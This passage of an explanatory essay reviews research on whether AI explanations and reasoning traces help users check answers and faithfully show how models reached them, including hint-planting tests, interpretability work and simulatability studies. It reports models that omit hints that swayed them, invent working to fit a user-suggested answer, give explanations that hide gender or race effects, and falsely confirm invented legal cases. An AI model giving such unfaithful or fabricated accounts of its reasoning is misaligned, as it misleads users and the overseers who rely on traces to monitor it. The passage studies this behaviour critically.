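- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map can't be undone, because an inverse could return that point to only one of the three. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check that the three points go to the same place. For the second point, the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as it should.

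Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification", but he thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients that could have taken any value must all be zero. Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation only afterwards, and Tao still has no completely satisfactory account of why one step works. Even so, nobody needs Fable's reasoning trace to know that the conjecture is false, and the counterexample would be just as valid however Alpöge had obtained it.

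Checkability varies even within mathematics. A single example can refute a general claim but can't prove one, and the Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Fok and Weld describe the same asymmetry in a maze. If an AI system says there is a way out and draws it, a person can check by tracing the line. If the line runs into a wall, she knows that this route fails, but there may be another.

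Medical advice is harder to check. The woman can look up whether ibuprofen strains the kidneys, and she can read the box, but she needs a blood test to learn the state of her own kidneys. She also has to judge whether the reply left out anything important, which is difficult for someone who doesn't already know what could be important. Trying the advice won't show whether it was good, because most people who take a risky combination for three days come to no harm.

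A moral judgment is even harder to check. Suppose she asks whether it would be wrong to move her mother into a care home after promising never to. The chatbot says it would be, because a promise to someone who depends on you binds you even at great cost. She can check that the conclusion follows, and she can correct the chatbot if it has the facts of the promise wrong. But some thoughtful people reject the premise about promises, and no empirical test can settle whether it is true.

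Fok and Weld cite the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who placed group tasks on a scale between problems where a person with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others and matters of judgment where nobody can. Moral questions have no agreed answers, so nobody can count how often convincing rationales accompany wrong moral judgments, and a user can't use Bayes' rule to work out how much a convincing rationale supports a chatbot's answer. The reply may still be useful if it raises a consideration the user had missed, but then she is weighing the consideration herself, and the chatbot's track record adds little.

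### Do explanations make checking easier in practice?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to check. Their test of success is whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They tabulated 29 tasks from earlier experiments. The explanation let people verify the answer in five tasks, including the maze, and the combination passed the test in all five. The explanation did not allow verification in the other 24. The combination failed in 21 of these, and in the remaining three it did well even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

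The pattern is very clean, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld already had the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. But their examples make the distinction believable. If a system says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence. If a system calls a film review positive and highlights a phrase about wonderful special effects, she would have to read further, because the review may go on to say the film was terrible.

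*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Eighty online workers judged whether tricky claims drawn from Wikipedia were true. Workers with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read the model's explanation were right 74% of the time. Those who read retrieved Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time but took two and a half times as long.

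Readers' accuracy depended heavily on whether the explanation reached the right verdict. They were right 87% of the time when it did, but only 35% of the time when it didn't. Workers who had no help were right 49% of the time on the claims the explanation got wrong. Showing readers arguments for both sides raised their accuracy on those claims to 56%, but lowered it to 73% on the claims the single explanation had gotten right. By the measure used above, a reader's agreement with the single explanation had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, similar to the ratios for the exam problems three years later.

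Newer studies mostly agree. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) had people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened species. 30% of the details were wrong. People who read a model's explanation worked quickly but caught fewer errors than those who had the full article. People given three retrieved paragraphs also saved time, and their accuracy was comparable to that of people with the full article. The design put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, found that people relied too much on the AI when shown its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence.

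Breaking explanations into smaller pieces might help if they fail because they are hard to check, but the evidence conflicts. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked reasoning faster and more accurately with three interactive formats than with a plain chain of thought. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split solutions to school maths problems into steps that each contained everything a reader needed to verify them. The 37 participants who saw this version rated it more useful and easier to use than the 43 who saw an ordinary chain of thought rated theirs. But the first group judged 62% of the answers correctly, against 68% for the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The new format also made the solutions about three times as long, which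 may have cancelled out the benefit.

Zhu and colleagues found that making the style of a justification simpler, more structured or more professional did not reliably help raters either. Adding new information did help. For maths, they had a model compare the solution with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones. These changes improved scores by roughly 2 to 9 points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The likelihood ratio explains why we would expect this result, since tidier wording can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one, while disagreement between attempts is more common when the answer is wrong.

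### Readers who cannot judge the premises

All of this assumes that the reader can judge the reasons she is given. A model might argue, "Anyone with healthy kidneys can safely take this drug for a week; your kidneys are healthy; so you can safely take it for a week." This argument is logically valid whether the drug is ibuprofen or one that would put her in hospital. If she cannot judge the premises, she learns only that the conclusion follows from them. A fluent model can produce a valid argument for almost any conclusion, so the argument's validity hardly changes the odds that the conclusion is true.

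A user can still catch a wrong explanation if it contradicts itself, but not if it is consistent. In Si and colleagues' study, noticing a contradiction was the most common way for people with only a wrong explanation to reach the right verdict, accounting for 41% of such cases. One explanation marked as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then listed a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx, New York.

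Participants in Palod and colleagues' study judged answers to exam problems, including some they said they could not solve. On those problems, participants who saw the full trace judged 59% of answers correctly, and those who saw a one-sided post-hoc explanation judged 51% correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Expertise helps, but it may help less as models improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and that simply combining their judgments beat the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

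Someone who never learned calculus can check only part of even the Jacobian counterexample. She can confirm that three points land in the same place, but that alone doesn't refute the conjecture, since squaring also sends both 3 and −3 to 9. The argument also requires the determinant to be −2 everywhere, and she has to rely on someone else to check that. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did so with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

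## Does the stated reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Suppose the woman with the sore back opens the panel above the chatbot's reply. The panel mentions the dose, the kidneys and the length of use, but not her remark that her sister says ibuprofen is fine. She can safely conclude that the remark made no difference only if the panel lists every important cause of the answer.

Researchers have tested whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer, mostly using full reasoning traces. Her panel shows a summary, which can leave out further detail, so she probably has less to go on than the researchers did.

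### Four conditions for a faithful trace

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. In its example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get √(25 + 144) = 13, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may write the same working but copy the 32 into its last line and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint.

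Causal relevance means that each step makes a difference to the answer. A researcher could test this by changing the 13 in the working to 14, which should change the answer from 30 to 31. If the model is copying the hint, it will answer 32 whatever the working gives for the third side, so the Pythagoras step is irrelevant even though it is correct.

Causal dependence means the answer comes from the stated reasoning. Here the working leads to 30, while the answer, 32, comes from the hint. This condition overlaps with relevance, but an answer can depend on the stated reasoning as a whole even if one or two steps have no effect on it.

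A trace is complete if it discloses every critical cause of the answer. The trace that ends in 32 is incomplete because it leaves out the hint. Barez and colleagues ask only for a correct simplified account, not a record of everything the network computes. If the model had ignored the hint and answered 30, a trace that never mentioned the hint could still be complete.

Soundness means that the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal case, the law. "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" is unsound. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The second statement is more convincing. If the model had written "the prompt gives the total as 32, so I will use that", it would have accurately reported poor reasoning. Soundness matters mainly for judging whether the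 answer is right.

A trace can also misdescribe how the model reached a correct answer. In another of the paper's examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. It later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without mentioning the change, and gets the right perimeter, although following its written steps would have given the wrong one.

### Planting a hint

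The planted hint is also the basis of a common test of faithfulness. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
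4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

If a model picks B without the hint and D with it, the hint very probably caused the change. If the trace gives only chemistry as the basis for D, it omits a cause of the answer.

In early experiments, models often gave reasoning that left out what had influenced their answers. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints in prompts and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Developers have since replaced both models.

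Young's newer results are better but vary widely by model. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a language model acting as judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. The study did not cover the proprietary models behind the most popular chatbots.

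DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit than in 2025, that the model may have been updated, and that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment. The increase is therefore weak evidence that traces have become more faithful.

The rate depends heavily on the method of judging. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three methods on the same 10,276 cases. A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an overall rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also examined the traces the program had missed. The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the 69.7% above because it had the stricter task of deciding whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

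| Hint | Cases in which it changed the answer | Phrase found in the trace | Judged to be a reason in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 67.9% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data in the question gives an answer key | 1,531 | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 79.8% | 77.7% |
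| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 87.7% | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion is the hint most like the sister's remark. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the opinion as a reason for the answer. If the woman could read the full trace and saw her sister mentioned, she would know that the remark might have influenced the answer, but not whether it had changed it.

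The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 when the program and panel judged, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 did. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness means little without knowing which hints and judge were used. Researchers using different hints and judges have reported 39%, 59%, 75% and 95% for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

Some answers may also have changed by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and Young compared one run with each hint to one run without it. Chance changes would matter most for weak hints, such as the model's supposed earlier answer, where only about 11% of answers changed. They would make the traces look less faithful than they are, because a faithful trace need not mention a hint that had no effect.

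In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final replies did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the reply. A simpler explanation is that the replies were short because the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer. Either way, a person who reads only the reply misses most of these mentions.

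### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also look inside the network and trace which components contribute to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a study that did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59.

The network used several routes at once. One estimated the total. Another worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

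That is the method children learn at school, and the text that models learn from often describes it. The model learned to describe addition from such text, but training separately shaped how it adds, by adjusting its weights until the answers came out right. Training doesn't guarantee that the description matches the computation.

The model gave this explanation after it had already answered 95 without writing any working, so the example doesn't show that a trace written before an answer is unfaithful. The explanation was partly right, since the network did use the last digits, and anyone can use the explanation to check the sum. But someone who relied on it to work out which sums the model might get wrong would be studying the wrong method.

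The same study also examined steps that the model wrote before giving its answer. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the computation, and the model got the root right whatever answer the user suggested. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, then wrote this down as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps changed to fit it.

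So the same model can give an accurate account of its reasoning on one problem and an invented one on the next, and readers can't tell which is which from the style. The study covers a few problems on an old model, and its tracing method captures only part of the computation, so it doesn't show how often current models give either kind of account.

A trace can also be more informative when the task is hard. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that on a hard enough task the model has to write down its intermediate steps, so the trace must be part of what produces the answer. On easy tasks, the model can often reach the answer another way. In one experiment, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

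*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the reasoning traces of frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, useful for detecting misbehaviour, and that longer traces are typically more useful. It also warns that traces may become less useful if training methods change or models keep growing. Newer models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down.

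### Can a trace be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. They were responding to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper, among others. They argue that a network does many things at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave something out. A trace that omits the hint may still describe other things that contributed to the answer.

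The paper first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. The paper then tested these supposedly unfaithful traces in other ways.

In one test, the researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots. They counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed, since this meant the trace had contributed to it. More than 20% of the traces were faithful in many of the settings, and 60% in the best one. In a second test, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

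They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 traces for each question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If c of the n remaining traces mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of k traces includes at least one mention is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability came close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. When the hint was in hidden data or marked with black squares, extra traces made little difference.

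Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign that the traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the probability of finding at least one mention of the hint has to rise with the number of traces, k, if any of the traces mention it. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. The 13% figure is the relevant one for a user, who normally reads one trace.

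Their strongest evidence comes from swapping traces. They took a trace that the model had written after seeing the hint, but which did not mention it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. They then measured how much the trace alone raised the probability of the hinted answer:

effect through the trace = P(hinted answer | no hint, trace written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, trace written without the hint)

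To measure the hint's direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the trace written without it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. So the hint changed what the model wrote, which then changed the answer, and such traces are not just written after the model has decided.

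Results for larger models were more mixed. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B again showed effects through the trace in several settings, but when the hint was in hidden data, Qwen's traces made the hinted answer less likely. The study also used a language model to look for mentions of the hint, and it found only 31% of those that people found. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated the first two tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

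Barez and colleagues answer that even if hint tests overstate the problem, any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. They accept that an incomplete trace can still be informative. They also warn that the alternative tests are also flawed, because deleting or altering a step may make a trace so unlike anything the model would write that the model's answer changes for that reason alone.

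The two sides disagree less about the facts than about which omissions are serious. Suppose the sister's remark led the chatbot to fill its trace with mostly reassuring considerations, which then led it to say yes. Zaman and Srivastava could point out that these considerations did help produce the answer. Barez and colleagues could reply that the trace left out why the chatbot focused on them. Both would be right, but the omission matters more to the woman, because she can't tell from a trace that doesn't mention her sister's remark whether the remark influenced it.

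### How much research relies on faithful traces?

Barez and colleagues also examined how other researchers use traces. They collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o sort them into five levels based on excerpts. Papers at the lowest level did not claim that the trace explained the model. In the top two levels, a central claim depended on the trace being faithful. For example, a paper might diagnose a model's errors by reading its traces, or argue that a system was safe to deploy because people could see its reasoning.

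The top two levels included 217 papers, or 21.7%. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes have serious consequences: 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. In law and finance, it was 3 of 13. The share did not fall during the period, although evidence against faithfulness accumulated.

The overall figure of 21.7% may be too high. The researchers classified 100 of the papers themselves without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed with 10 of its placements in the top two levels. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o had put about 22 of the 100 there, so the researchers rejected nearly half. Most of the 10 papers used traces as part of a method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that the traces explained anything. Even if the true figure is half of 21.7%, about 11% of papers still make a claim that often fails the tests.

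### Can language models explain themselves at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a stronger claim than Barez and colleagues. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and generates more text, without consulting a record of the weights, training data or internal activity that produced the answer. Sarkar concludes that the new text cannot reflect that process, "accurately or otherwise", and proposes calling it an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

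One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyers treated this reply as independent confirmation, but it came from the same system that had invented the cases.

Sarkar's warning is good, but the claim of impossibility is too strong. Sarkar wrote before models trained to produce long reasoning traces became common. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava showed by swapping traces that it can help cause the answer. Sarkar's argument is stronger for explanations given after the answer, but even these can be right. A model that has just divided a £96 bill by eight may correctly say that it did, even with no access to its own workings, because division is the obvious way to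 split a bill.

A model might also have some access to how it reached its answer. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, the computation for each new word draws on intermediate results from earlier words in the conversation, so information about how an answer arose could reach a later explanation. Experiments are needed to test whether it does. Šekrst's condition, that the state described must have helped cause the report, is a reasonable standard for them. In the addition example, the explanation shows little sign of such access.

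Sarkar thinks these texts can still be useful. Like Fok and Weld, Sarkar thinks people mostly need help checking the output, so someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model needs an explanation of the formula. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it cannot, and then give arguments for and against its answer. The woman could use such arguments to examine the advice about ibuprofen without mistaking them for an account of how the model reached it.

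### Are people any better?

People also give wrong accounts of their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed many experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People often explain a choice by relying on a general theory of what would cause such a choice. Their explanation is accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

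In their best-known study, shoppers judged the quality of clothing laid out in a row. According to the essay *The limits of introspection*, they chose the item on the far right four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by other features of the clothing. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, no shopper mentioned the position of an item, and almost all denied its effect when asked directly. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested likewise justified their choices without mentioning the order of the options.

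Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Many then changed their opinions, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions instead of their old ones.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical conclusion confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper may accurately report what went through her mind, such as the feel of the fabric, without knowing that the item's position influenced her. Similarly, a model's trace can record the considerations that led to its answer but omit whatever led the model to those considerations.

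Barez and colleagues give three reasons to require faithfulness from a model even though people's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. First, in important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and qualifications, while people often use a chain of thought without any such check. Second, training can make a model's written reasoning diverge from its computation, even by accident, and people do not normally go through anything similar. Third, researchers can examine a model's internals in ways that would be wrong with a person, which makes faithfulness a practical goal.

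The first argument is the strongest, and it suggests that the standard is not really stricter. The woman trusts a pharmacist because of the training, the licence and the patient records, not because pharmacists have unusual insight into their own minds. She would do so even if the pharmacist could not say exactly why ibuprofen came to mind. A chatbot's description of its own reasoning deserves no more trust than a person's unless something else supports it.

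### What a user may infer

If a trace contains the line "her sister has already said it is fine, so I can be reassuring", the woman has good reason to suspect that her sister's remark affected the answer. She can't be certain, since a trace can mention something that had no effect on the answer. But she can learn from the line about a possible problem she might not have thought of herself.

A trace that doesn't give the sister's remark as a reason is weaker evidence about whether the remark changed the answer. In Young's experiment, the professor's opinion changed the answer in 34% of runs, and by the stricter standard the trace gave it as a reason in 54% of those cases. If the same figures held for the sister's remark, and traces never gave it as a reason when it had no effect, the woman should start with a 34% chance that the remark changed the answer. If the trace then didn't give it as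 a reason, the chance would fall to about 19%. With the 25% acknowledgment rate reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would fall only to about 28%.

A trace can therefore reveal a factor that influenced the answer, but factors it doesn't mention may also have played a part. If she wants to know whether her sister's remark mattered, she can use the researchers' method and ask the same question without the remark in a new conversation. She can repeat both versions a few times in case the answers vary by chance.

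## Can a user predict the model's behaviour from its explanations?

The woman with the sore back can ask the chatbot her question again without her sister's remark, but she can't test every change that might matter. A good explanation should let her predict the effects of some changes without testing them. If the explanation includes a warning that ibuprofen would be risky with a diuretic, she can predict that the chatbot would have answered differently if she had mentioned taking one. If it covers only how long she plans to take the ibuprofen, she will probably predict that mentioning a diuretic would have made no difference.

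Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to changed versions of a question. Researchers can measure it without knowing what happened inside the network, by asking the model the changed question and checking the prediction against its answer. Unlike hint tests, this method still works on models that have learned to ignore planted hints.

### How the test works

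The largest study of this kind comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They start from the principle that anyone who reads a faithful explanation should become better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. The test has five steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it reads a short profile of an employee and predicts whether she will soon leave the company.
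2. The researchers choose a similar case that differs in one or two details, such as the employee's education and length of service.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original case, the first model's answer and the changed case. It predicts the first model's answer to the changed case.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the changed case, and the researchers compare both predictions with that answer.

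The prediction without the explanation is essential, because a predictor can often guess the second answer from the first. The researchers credit the explanation only with the improvement, which they express as a share of the largest improvement possible. They call this share normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. The gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 50% to 65% also gives 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the predictor did worse with the explanations.

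For most subjects, the changed cases came from real records. Altering details artificially can produce impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The study used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six were tables of facts about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The models used these descriptions to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, resignations and the success of a bank's marketing. The seventh dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers.

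### What the explanations added

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested. The gain, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows results for some of the models, including the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
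|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

These are substantial gains, but even with an explanation, predictors were wrong about GPT-5.2 almost one time in five. Some errors were unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen 3 32B, the researchers estimated that this variation limited the possible gain to about 78%, and the actual gain was 36%.

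The gain also varied by subject. It averaged 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations produced a gain of −30%.

Explanations helped the better predictors less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 percentage points, while the three weaker predictors improved by 11 or 12. Part of the improvement came from reducing the predictors' tendency to predict too often that the model would change its answer. Without explanations, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and with explanations it did so in 18%. Almost any firm defence of the original answer might have reduced this error somewhat, whether or not it described how the model had reached that answer.

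### Does a model know something special about itself?

If a model has privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks, its own explanations should lead to better predictions of its behaviour than another model's explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

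For all five model families, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its behaviour more than an outside model's explanations did. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points of normalized gain for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, and it persisted even when the outside model was stronger.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee in sales would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Claude stressed her low salary and junior post for someone of her age and education. The researchers then changed the case to an employee with a postgraduate education and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly anticipated a model's new answer when they had that model's own explanation, but were wrong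 when they had the other model's.

On average, though, the outside explanations helped nearly as much. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with outside ones. In every family, outside explanations produced at least 88% of the gain from the models' own explanations. A capable model given only the question and the answer could therefore supply most of what helped the predictors.

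The remaining advantage may come from training, which shapes both a model's answers and its explanations. For example, a model that has learned to associate short service with resignation may use that association to answer and then, separately, to explain the answer. Its explanation would then match its behaviour better than an outsider's would, even if the model could not observe how it reached that answer.

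Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested for privileged self-knowledge in *Would this change your answer?* by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Both learned from the same examples of their own and each other's behaviour. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Earlier studies that used planted hints had disagreed, so the evidence for such self-knowledge remains mixed.

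### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the proprietary models they listed. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

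In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of inaction, writing that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the genders, so the women were in the car and the men were crossing. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason in the first case and also swerved in the second.

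The stated principle does not depend on gender, so a reader who believed it would have predicted the second answer wrongly. Each model answered each version only once, however, so the difference between its answers might be due to chance rather than gender. Running both versions repeatedly could settle that.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave another misleading explanation when it predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000. The explanation gave her occupation as the dominant factor and did not mention race or marital status. But the model predicted a lower income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. Across the income data, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers conclude that models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, rather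 than hiding a social bias.

A user can't identify these explanations from the average gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations may have corrected ten predictions in every hundred and made four correct ones wrong. Asking a second reader may not help either, since all five predictors were wrong on the same cases.

The model's stated confidence gave some indication of how predictable the model was, but not of whether its answer was correct. When Claude Opus 4.5 marked its confidence in an answer as "high", its explanation improved predictions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for "medium" and 3 for "low". But across all the models, answers marked "high" were right 57% of the time, and the few marked "low" were right 68% of the time.

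### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

All the predictors in that study were models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, most of whom used language models often. The participants predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up question. For three kinds, a language model could write any follow-up question. The other four each made a specific edit to the original question: reversing an assumption (GPT-4 made this edit), adding context, replacing a key word, or weakening or strengthening a word such as "all".

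One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars have a different purpose, shape and weight, and that the game would probably damage them. The follow-up question was whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to the right size, shape and weight. That would remove the objections about shape and weight, but the statues would still be awards and might still break. The explanation lists all these reasons without indicating which one decided the answer, so it is little help in predicting GPT-4's answer to the follow-up.

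Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. No group saw the questions twice without explanations, so some of that rise may have come from seeing them a second time. But if participants had simply become better informed, their accuracy should have risen more.

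| Kind of changed question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced key word | 76% | 80% |
| Weaker or stronger wording | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Participants' notes suggest the effect was uneven because explanations helped when they stated a criterion that participants could apply directly to the new question, but could also distract them. One participant correctly predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question about police officers, then switched to a wrong prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The comparison seemed relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer.

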